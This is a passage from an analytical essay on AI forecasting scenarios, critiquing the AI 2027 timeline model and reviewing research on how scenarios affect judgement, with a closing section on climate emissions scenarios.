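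Tang hopes to show that deliberation can be faster than ordinary polling, and told SayIt in 2025 about work to extend it to all 435 US congressional districts. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues nearly the opposite, that deliberation may usefully slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe, though the delay helps only if the companies wait for the decision.

It would be better to hold the assembly before the emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens could set limits in advance within which officials may act quickly, and later review whether the officials acted legitimately. For instance, an assembly could decide that hospital staff must always be able to switch off an AI that ranks patients by urgency. Its members could set that rule without knowing when a more capable AI will arrive, and the rule would still make sense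 if the forecast moved by two years.

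## What a story adds that the model does not contain

A forecasting model gives a range of possible dates. To turn it into a story, writers have to pick one date, decide what presidents and companies want, and choose where to end. Critics of narrative forecasts say that readers don't notice these choices and mistake them for the model's results. *AI 2027* is a good test of this criticism because its model is public and outsiders have examined it in detail.

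### Where the assumptions enter

*AI 2027* moves forward one plausible step at a time. *Thoughts on AI 2027* is a mostly admiring personal essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. The essay compares the story's method to planning a building project by imagining each stage going as it should, and people who plan that way usually finish late.

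Readers can also mistake the most likely date for the expected one. In the story, March 2027 brings a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Kokotajlo's median for this at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. With Lifland's settings, the team's two models gave August 2027 and December 2028, so the story's date is earlier than all four estimates.

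The writers also have to give governments and companies motives. *AI 2027* has one leading American company, with rivals at least three months behind. The MIRI essayist thought this "very wrong", because several companies were roughly level. The size of the lead affects the plot, because a company with a clear lead can pause for a few months to make its AI safer, while a company whose rivals are weeks behind may feel that it can't. The essayist also doubted that China would suddenly "wake up" to AI in mid-2026, and the team's own grading has since supported that doubt. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complained that the story leaves out the option of working with China, which the team's later *Plan A* depends on.

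Leaving out shocks makes the story too uneventful and biases its date. The MIRI essayist lists tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan and sudden new laws, and argues that such events can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. Suppose a project should take 30 months, but has a one-in-three chance of a shock that adds a year and a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough that saves three months. The most likely outcome is still 30 months, but the average is nearly 34.

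Finally, the writer of a story must choose when it ends. The MIRI essayist finds only the story's catastrophic ending realistic, but also points out that nobody involved is more than 95% sure that transformative AI will arrive within twenty years. The essayist recalls Kokotajlo, the story's lead author, saying that he would be much less pessimistic about superintelligence built after 2030. The story is over by then, so it leaves out the futures he finds most hopeful.

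Few critics challenged any of this. In July 2025, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2025) observed in *My response to AI 2027* that most critical responses were about the scenario's speed. The most thorough was by titotal, a computational physicist who read the roughly 300 lines of code used to produce the dates.

### How the shape of a curve set the date

In the simpler of its two models, the team started with an AI that could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and assumed that the first doubling of this time horizon would take 4.5 months. On the superexponential curve, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the second took about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6.

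*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* explains that those times add up to a finite total. The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 45 however large *n* becomes. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. After that, the formula gives nonsense, such as the negative and partly imaginary time horizon titotal got for 2030.

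The table shows that the other assumptions matter little once a forecaster has chosen this curve. It assumes a 2,000-hour working year and leaves out the speedup from AIs helping with AI research, which the model adds separately. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while another forecaster on the team thought six weeks would be enough.

| Time horizon needed | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
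|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 103 months | 41 months |
| 1 trillion years | 238 months | Just under 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, a forecaster who required a trillion years instead of six weeks would wait only about 16 months longer. The starting point also has little effect. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation still gave a median of 2035.

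The limit does depend on the 10%. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45, and at 15% it would be 30. Yet the original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, and titotal could find no explanation for the choice.

The AI Futures Project replied that the nanosecond test was unfair because an AI that much weaker should also start with a longer doubling time, since doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. This answers the nanosecond example well but doesn't justify choosing 10%. Lifland later tried to estimate the figure from his own experience of coding, without looking at what his answers implied. They implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier as tasks lengthen from hours to weeks, and about 30% easier from weeks to years. He called this weak evidence, though he had little other evidence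 to use.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the curve should bend upwards at all. Lifland argued that longer tasks need few new skills, but titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and examples of short tasks are far more common than examples of year-long ones.

The team dropped one of its arguments for acceleration, which was that companies now release finished models within weeks instead of holding them back for months. When that delay shrinks, release dates make progress look faster than it is, so the shorter delay weakened the case for acceleration.

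### Six curves through the same data

Many curves fit the data, which had only 11 points. For example, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and could see almost no difference in how well they matched the past. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave one of a few months. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* then sets out six possible futures, none of which titotal endorses.

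| Assumption | Reaches 6 weeks | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter, and the oldest data don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The team's accelerating curve, with its other forecaster's middle settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–25 continues steadily | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues steadily | 2031 | 2035 |
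| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

Anyone can follow the left-hand column, and each row would make a different story. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited the team's own blog. But *AI 2027* presented one story, and its readers had no way of knowing that a small change to the curve would have moved the events by several years.

### Where the write-up and the code differed

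The team's preferred model started from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve, fitted to past scores, that projected AIs would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had typed in, not that curve. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031.

titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised after learning that the write-up listed the typed-in dates in a table, but still thought the write-up implied that the curve fed into the model. The AI Futures Project replied that the curve had informed the forecasters' judgement, agreed that this wasn't fully clear, and added a clarifying sentence. It also more or less conceded that the RE-Bench step had no point, and blamed lack of time.

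A more serious problem appeared when titotal ran the model backwards. The model implied that AI had made research in 2022 slower than it would have been without AI. The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug that made AI speed up research about 3.1-fold at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, instead of the 1.9-fold Lifland had intended. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later.

Other fixes, many prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, had a larger combined effect. With all of them in place, the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

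The team also published a graph beside the story, but titotal's report showed that it did not come from the model. The graph's caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the model used 10%. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph as early, weak support for their forecast. The AI Futures Project apologised for the bug in the graph, but argued that the mistake had understated its case, because the model's central path rose more slowly in 2025 than the graph's curve and new results would have exceeded it by more.

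### "Research-backed" and what readers heard

The AI Futures Project disagrees that its model was bad. It argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that a model plus vibes is better than vibes alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will transform legal work, and refusing to think about it usually amounts to assuming that the change is far off. The team also argues that a 30% chance by the end of 2027 is still high enough to take the story seriously. That seems right, but the corrected median was more than two and a half years after the date in the plot.

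Some defenders of the story said that the team had formed its view on much wider grounds and had used the model only to check that the view did not clash with known trends. The AI Futures Project also says that its views never rested on the model alone, and that many researchers at AI companies thought 2027 plausible too. But Lifland has said that the modelling did shift his dates and Kokotajlo's, so it was more than a check.

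If the model was mainly a check, it was a weak one. A check is useful only if it could have failed, and the data fit curves that reach the target at any time from 2026 onward, as well as curves that never reach it. A team that already expected 2027 could find a curve that matched that date without being dishonest.

This defence also means that a reader should treat *AI 2027* as the considered opinion of people who know the field well and have forecast it well before. That opinion is useful, but most people would take "research-backed" to mean that the research produced the dates. The website's front page carefully described the story as a best guess "informed by" trends, war games and expert feedback. The timelines supplement had no equally clear warning until after the critique, when the team added that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Almost a million people had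 visited the site in the first few weeks.

The two sides disagree less about how to handle the uncertainty than the critique's title suggests. Both recommend plans that would work across a wide range of dates, and the team adds that the range must include near ones.

### What faster progress in 2026 can show

Events in 2026 have supported the general direction of the team's forecasts. AI progress sped up, and the forecasters brought their dates forward again. This is evidence against the slow rows of the table above, and against the view that dates in the late 2020s were absurd.

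A year of fast progress doesn't show that the 2025 model was sound, because it supports a critic who expected a steady fast trend nearly as well as it supports the team. Over the model's first year, the accelerating curve takes the time horizon from 15 minutes to about 1 hour 55 minutes, and steady doubling every 4.5 months takes it to about 1 hour 35 minutes. METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish the two. By the 45th month, the accelerating curve has reached infinity, while steady doubling has reached about six weeks.

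The forecasts in the two fastest rows were wrong, since mid-2026 passed without a superhuman coder. One of these forecasts used the team's own accelerating curve with one forecaster's middle settings.

### Eight steps at 80%

Another common objection is that a story can seem more likely than it is. If a story needs eight independent events to happen, and each is 80% likely, the chance that all eight happen is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A reader who found every step convincing would probably have guessed much higher.

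Marcus makes the point with lower probabilities. He gives each of eight steps in *AI 2027* a 5% chance, which he calls generous, and multiplies them to get about a one in 26 billion chance that all eight happen.

But he assumes independence "for simplicity", and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research goes well in general, which gives each step a 95% chance, and a 25% chance that it goes badly, which gives each step a 35% chance. Each step is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all eight happen is now about 50%. If the steps always happened or failed together, it would be 80%. Correlation can also lower the chance of all eight. For example, a government that learns of a stolen model may be more likely to stop the race that the later steps require.

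Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the probability of each step in a chain of events, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. People may still disagree about whether the forecasters really imagined that changed world or just looked at today's. A forecaster who gives AI-run research labs a 5% chance in a world that already has superhuman coders may have a good reason, but she should explain it.

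A low probability for one story is also weaker evidence against catastrophe than it seems, because every detailed future is improbable. A story in which AI stalls in 2027, investors flee and the leading companies merge would be improbable too. Readers need the probability of the whole group of futures that end the same way. If ten separate paths to catastrophe each had a 2% chance and no two could both happen, their combined chance would be 20%, even though a critic could correctly call each one unlikely.

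This reply only explains why the story should not be singled out. A reader who wants a reason to think the group as a whole is likely has to go back to the model or to the team's judgement.

### Good stories and dull ones

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom suggested that people may judge a future plausible because it resembles films and novels they know, which he called good-story bias. Hardly any films show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, since the heroes would have nothing to do, so that possibility may seem more far-fetched than a war against robots. He advised raising probability estimates for boring scenarios and lowering them for exciting ones.

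*AI 2027* includes spies, a stolen model, sabotage in the laboratory and a tense committee vote. A reader who takes Bostrom's advice should consider those elements a little less likely than they seem, particularly because the team rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The reader should also give more weight to dull futures, such as one in which companies gradually hand over decisions to AIs and nobody can say when the companies lost control.

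Bostrom thought that correcting for good-story bias might well raise the estimated total risk of extinction, because some of the dull futures are fatal too, so the bias is not a reason to think the overall danger is smaller. He presented the bias as a supposition and described the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous.

### What the numbers hide

Models have unexamined assumptions too, and a story can reveal them. The published forecasts included an "all things considered" version that adjusted the model's dates for geopolitics and the economy but, as titotal noted, the team gave no further information about how it made those adjustments. In the story, the same kind of judgement becomes a Chinese theft and a White House reaction, which readers can dispute in ways they could not dispute a median date. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to treating governments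 as rational actors at all, arguing that a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy overnight.

A single date can also hide what forecasters disagree about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people may expect the same rise in test scores and still give very different dates, because one of them thinks the tests are a weaker measure of real ability. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. A story has to show what the AI with the high score can do in an office, and a reader who has worked in one can judge whether that is believable.

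A time horizon also depends on the type of task, which the number alone doesn't show. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AIs' time horizon is about 20 times longer on one class of easily checked software tasks but shorter on typical work inside AI companies. The author had expected a factor of about four for the easily checked tasks. "A time horizon of one month" could therefore describe AIs with quite different abilities, and a writer who puts one into a scene must decide which tasks it can do.

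Stories also provoke people to respond. Alexander hoped readers would say "that's totally wrong" and write their own version, and Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. For the team's contest, titotal wrote a rival story, "Slopworld", though not as a forecast. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thinks people get critiques as good as titotal's by posting a long wrong answer on the internet.

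Still, the objection that moved the model's median by nine months came from someone who could read code. Changing the settings is not enough to find such a fault. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, describes how its author had earlier tried the simulation, distrusted the accelerating curve and set that curve's probability to about zero, but missed many of the other problems.

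## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

Critics say that a detailed story makes the future it describes seem too likely, while scenario planners say that considering several stories makes people more open-minded. Psychologists and management researchers have been testing both claims for more than forty years, but their studies have measured different things, so the results are easy to misread.

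At least four outcomes matter for AI risk estimates. Concern means how worried a reader is. Understanding means whether she can explain how the harm would come about and the assumptions behind the estimate. Calibration means whether her probabilities match events, so that things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Ability to object means whether she can find a weak assumption and give a reason against it. A story could improve one outcome and damage another, for instance by making a reader more worried and less well calibrated.

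### Transport planners and their assigned futures

The study closest to real planning is *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). The researchers ran workshops at three American public agencies that had to decide which roads, railways and ports to invest in for freight transport over the next 30 years. The participants included company heads, transport executives and government planners, and they knew that the agencies would use their advice.

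A few days beforehand, each participant said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. They then spent a morning on one of three or four scenarios, assigned at random within each profession. They watched a video about that future, discussed it, and divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future. Then they answered the original questions again. After lunch the groups presented their results to each other, and everyone answered a third time.

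In the first workshop, 189 of 343 judgements (55%) had changed by the end of the day, and in the second, 198 of 285 (about 70%) had. Some of these changes were only in confidence, and the second workshop used a finer scale, so smaller shifts counted. But average confidence in the second workshop rose only from 0.811 to 0.814, because the increases and decreases almost cancelled out.

The morning session is the most relevant to anyone who plans to show people a single scenario. In the second workshop, 288 of 404 judgements changed after one scenario, with 47% of the changes in favour of the investment and 53% against. When a group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 39 of the 62 changed judgements (63%) moved in its favour. When the group had voted an investment wasteful, 48 of 70 (69%) moved against it.

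The questionnaire asked what the agency should do, not what it should do if the assigned scenario came true. The scenario that participants were randomly assigned therefore seems to have influenced their advice about the real future. If a citizens' assembly read only a story about a stolen AI model, its members might likewise lean towards spending on security, even if they had no new reason to expect a theft.

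This pull was moderate, and the evidence for it is weakened because the groups' own votes decided which investments counted as useful. If colleagues had persuaded a participant to support a port for reasons unrelated to the scenario, she would probably have both voted for it and recommended it.

People who were already certain changed only 37% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71% overall. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the difference may be partly an artefact, since someone who is certain that a port is a good investment can't become any more favourable to it.

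The third workshop tested whether seeing several scenarios makes people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, ranging from building specific projects to setting money aside. After the workshop, the share of choices for building specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%.

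None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some people would have changed their answers just because they were asked twice, or because they had spent a day talking to other experts. The statistical tests also treated the 351 choices in the third workshop as independent, although they came from only 27 people. The results are good evidence that people can change their minds a lot over a day of scenario planning, but they don't show how much of the change the scenarios caused, or whether it improved anyone's judgement.

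### Do scenarios make people more or less confident?

Two earlier experiments reached opposite conclusions about how scenarios affect confidence. In 1993, Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities they had chosen themselves, such as a company's market share. The students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges around their forecasts.

In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology undergraduates forecast social trends fifty years ahead, including the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Phadnis and colleagues report that students who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that read none.

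Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may disagree because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The second reason would matter for AI, because most lay readers are more like an undergraduate guessing at Chicago's murder rate in fifty years than a manager forecasting her own profits. If that reason is right, a scenario may make them more confident in their guess without giving them much reason to be. But this is speculation based on two small sets of studies of students, and the transport experts showed no overall change in either direction.

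Losing confidence isn't always an improvement either. Suppose a reader expects AI to automate coding between 2028 and 2030, then widens her range to 2027 to 2045 after reading four scenarios. This improves her calibration if she had been overconfident, but worsens it if she had good reasons for the narrow range. Finding out which would require comparing forecasts with outcomes, and neither experiment did this.

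Schoemaker thought that scenarios work by using one bias to partly offset another. People are usually too confident that the future they expect will happen, and a vivid story makes some other future seem more likely than it should. This defence works only if the two errors are about the same size, and a planner has no obvious way to check that.

Some evidence suggests that scenarios also reduce framing bias. People often choose differently when the same facts are described differently, for example as 90% of hospitals staying open or 10% closing. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias and led to better decisions than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the second finding may only show that they were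 more satisfied with them.

### Adding a cause to a forecast

The best-known evidence against detailed stories is an experiment about a bank teller. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and argued that people were judging how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was.

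Some critics think the students just understood the question differently than intended. When the options are "a bank teller" and "a feminist bank teller", it is natural to assume the first means a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error became less common, but 57% of 75 students still made it, so misunderstanding probably explains only part of the original result.

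Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version with professional forecasters, which is closer to the problem with AI scenarios. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding an event more than tripled the estimate, although it could only lower the true probability.

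They suggested that this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens than to judge how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to a suspension 30% of the time. The chance of both is 0.3%. But the 30% comes to mind first, and if she doesn't adjust far enough down from it, her answer will be too high. A reader of *AI 2027* may make the same mistake if she finds it easy to believe that a stolen model would intensify the race with China and forgets to ask how likely the theft is.

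A smaller experiment supports the idea that the causal link persuades people. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. They asked another group about two men, one who had had a heart attack and one who was over 55. Age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

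In the Istanbul experiment, the higher estimate from the group that read the longer version may have been the better one. No forecaster saw both versions, so the group that considered only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, while the longer version could have reminded the other group of a real danger. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which was further from the truth. Similarly, someone who raises her estimate of an AI catastrophe after reading a story may have been misled by the detail or may have learned of a danger she had overlooked.

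Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but warned that relying on them mainly to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading. They also found that people make the error much less often when they think about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. A scenario writer could try this by asking readers to imagine 100 possible futures and say in how many a company loses control of its AI, then in how many of those a theft came first.

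### Probabilities that add up to 158%

Splitting one future into several can cause a related error, where people give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years recording experts' political forecasts, and put some of the experts through a scenario exercise. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they first estimated the chance that Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec was debating independence. They then gave a probability to each of many more detailed futures, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. Their probabilities for all the possibilities added up to 100% before the exercise, as they should, but to 158% on average afterwards.

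Tetlock called experts who combine many ideas and often change their minds "foxes", and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast best, but in this exercise they did worst, giving probabilities that added up to 209%. According to Econlib (2006), foxes who specialised in the country in question were the most affected, and both this exercise and a similar one on Japan's economy raised people's probabilities for events that never happened. The hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) found a similar habit in studies of how experts reason about history. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory were more likely to reject claims that events had nearly turned out differently.

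Scaling the probabilities back down to 100% may not help. Tetlock's experts had to do this, but the foxes' adjusted forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. An invented example shows why. An expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays together and a 30% chance that it breaks up. She then thinks of five ways it could break up, finds each one believable, and gives each 15%. With the 70% for staying together, her total is now 145%, and scaling it back to 100% leaves a 52% chance of a break-up. Her estimate has risen by 22 percentage points because she described a break-up in more detail, although she learned nothing new about Canada.

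AI scenarios could easily have the same effect. A workshop might describe ten ways to lose control of an AI and only one future in which nothing much goes wrong, since there is less to say about that one. Organisers could reduce the problem by first asking participants for the overall chance of losing control, then having them divide it among the ten scenarios.

Tetlock's result has limits as evidence about AI. It comes from a couple of topics, and in Canada's case the status quo survived. If Quebec had left, the foxes' higher estimates might have looked accurate. The sums would still have been wrong, since probabilities can't add up to 158%, but the loss of accuracy depended partly on what happened.

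Combining many people's estimates can reduce some of these errors. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* reports that analysts were also prone to errors when someone split a possibility into parts, and that a structured technique for comparing hypotheses did not make them more accurate. When the researchers made each analyst's probabilities consistent and then pooled them, the average error fell by 61%. That figure covers both steps, so a reader who only makes her own probabilities consistent shouldn't expect as large a gain.

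### A test against real events

Few experiments have tested scenario methods against actual events. The largest was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to one of two kinds of training or to none. The training took about 45 minutes.

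Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

The volunteers then forecast political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scored 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it didn't. The table shows the first year's average scores for forecasts made in the first and last weeks that a question was open.

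| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Across all the questions, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. The benefit was small, and teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams in the last week. In the second year, the researchers kept only the probability training.

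This is the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can improve forecasts. It also helps explain Tetlock's earlier result, because the training directly warned about the mistake his experts had made. Imagining more futures may help people who also know how to keep their probabilities consistent, but the researchers did not test the two parts of the training separately.

The result is weak evidence about lay readers of *AI 2027*, because the volunteers learned a method for inventing futures rather than reading one that someone else had invented. They also all had degrees, and their questions stayed open for about three months on average, while a question about superintelligence could stay open for decades. Still, the result supports keeping stories and probabilities together. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) later proposed doing so by having forecasters judge how likely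 different scenarios are.

### Stories about AI and how worried people are

Experiments on AI stories have mostly measured people's reactions. In one, 1,794 people recruited online in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one describing an individual victim and the other giving statistics about the size of the problem. The researchers measured how concerned people were before and after reading.

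Every story raised concern, but the versions with a victim raised it significantly more. Readers also rated those versions more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically accounted for the extra concern. This fits earlier research in which people wanted to help one person in need more than they wanted to help many.

The most compelling story was a fictional one, set in the future, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The others resembled news reports. Concern therefore doesn't seem to depend much on whether something has already happened. The experiment did not show that readers became better at judging how likely an attack was, and the researchers took no position on whether making people more concerned is good. A campaigner might still take the result as advice to write about victims.

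In a second experiment, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos tested whether people would see a policy's effects in a story (*Simulating Policy Impacts*). They had the language model GPT-4 write short stories, set in the United States in 2029, about the harms that Kieslich and colleagues had drawn from their participants' stories. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if the EU's labelling rule for AI-generated content had become law.

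The researchers kept 117 pairs of stories. They dropped 11 of the 50 kinds of harm, including discrimination and physical harm, because GPT-4 repeatedly wrote about something else. They recruited 234 Americans to rate the stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated three pairs, and six people rated each pair. Half of the raters saw the version with the law before the one without it.

| What people rated | Average without the law | Change with the law |
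|---|---|---|
| How severe the harm was | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| How many people it could affect | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| How far it fell on vulnerable people | 3.06 | −0.13 |
| How plausible the story was | 3.94 | −0.03 |

People thought the law made the harms somewhat less severe, particularly for copyright, personal autonomy and jobs. They saw no significant improvement for education, security or social cohesion. The average severity rating for "media fatigue" rose slightly, perhaps because labels give people more to read.

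These ratings are weak evidence about what the law would do, because GPT-4 wrote the law's effects into the stories. In one story, an AI-written article about a false scandal forces a politician out of a race. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label, and voters pay attention to the fact-checkers. Readers will naturally rate the harm in that version as less severe. But the story is written as if voters notice labels, and whether real voters do is the main question about such a law.

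The plausibility ratings did not reveal this problem, because people found the two versions almost equally believable. A ministry that relied on such ratings could mistake a language model's convincing story for evidence that its policy works. Barnett and colleagues present their method as a cheap first step before experiments and pilot schemes, and think that policy experts should check whether the described effects are plausible. This use seems reasonable, especially if the story's assumptions about the law appear beside the ratings.

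### Recognising an objection and making one

None of these experiments tested whether a scenario helps people explain an AI risk estimate or find its weakest assumption. The AI experiments measured concern and perceived severity. Tetlock's exercise and the forecasting tournament measured accuracy, but on political and economic questions. Understanding and the ability to object are much harder to measure with a rating scale, which may be one reason researchers have studied them less.

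Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people recognise a good objection when shown one. They showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. The first was that she is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The second was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most of the students (65%) found the second argument more convincing, although it is invalid.

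People did better on a gambling problem with the same logic, where 76% of 88 students picked the valid argument about which sequence of dice rolls was the better bet. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a bet makes people consider exactly when each option would pay out. This suggests that asking readers of a scenario what they would bet on, and what would make them lose, is an easy way to help them.

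In both cases, the researchers had written the objection. Readers who have to find their own have a harder task, and a gripping story may make it harder still by holding their attention on the plot. But a story set somewhere they know well, such as a hospital or an office, could help them notice mistakes. Phadnis and colleagues suggest recording the reasons people give for their choices, since a scenario could change someone's reasons without changing their decision.

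SaferAI tested its own review process by having an expert look for false numbers in a risk model. Researchers could adapt this test to see how well lay people find errors in a risk estimate presented in different formats. They could give randomly chosen groups the same AI risk estimate as a story, a table of probabilities, or both, with the same few deliberate errors in each version. They could then measure how many errors each group found, how often it rejected something true, and how worried its members were. If the group that read only the story was the most worried and found the fewest errors, campaigners and organisers of citizens' assemblies would have good reason to use different material.

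## What climate scenarios show

Climate researchers have published stories and models together for more than 25 years, leaving a long record of how people use and misread them. That record is useful for AI because climate researchers face a similar problem. They can measure some of what they need to know, but they have to guess what governments, companies and inventors will do for the rest of the century.

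### From a story to a temperature

An emissions scenario describes how much greenhouse gas the world might release, and why. It covers the whole world over decades, unlike the storylines some climate scientists write about single floods. Each scenario starts with a narrative about society, and modellers widely use five standard ones, such as "regional rivalry" and "fossil-fuelled development". Each narrative has its own figures for population, economic growth and technology. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that the population in the middle-of-the-road narrative is now 9.9 billion in 2100, a billion more than in the original version.

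An integrated assessment model, which simulates the economy, energy and land use, turns those figures into emissions, and a climate model turns the emissions into warming. Detailed climate models take so much computing time that research groups share a small set of scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest set of seven. The model results will feed into the next assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science.

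Different narratives can lead to much the same emissions. When modellers built the new "High" scenario, regional rivalry and fossil-fuelled development produced similar emissions. They chose rivalry because a fragmented world would struggle more to adapt, which makes it more useful for studying the dangers. So a reader who finds that world hard to believe has not shown that its emissions are impossible.

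| Scenario | Climate policy | Net CO₂ released, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the highest in the previous set | None | 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | Governments roll back existing policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Very Low | Strict enough to keep warming as low as is plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

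Hausfather calculated the warming with 841 versions of a simple climate model, all consistent with past observations. The ranges are therefore probabilities conditional on the emissions. If the world follows the Medium scenario, it has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probability that the world will follow that scenario. The physical uncertainty is large compared with the differences between some scenarios. The range for Medium is 1.7°C wide, while the central estimates for Medium and High are only 0.4°C apart.

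All seven scenarios leave out the damage that climate change would do, including to economic growth. This makes sense because other researchers use the scenarios to estimate that damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. But someone who read the High narrative as a picture of life in 2100 would get too optimistic an impression.

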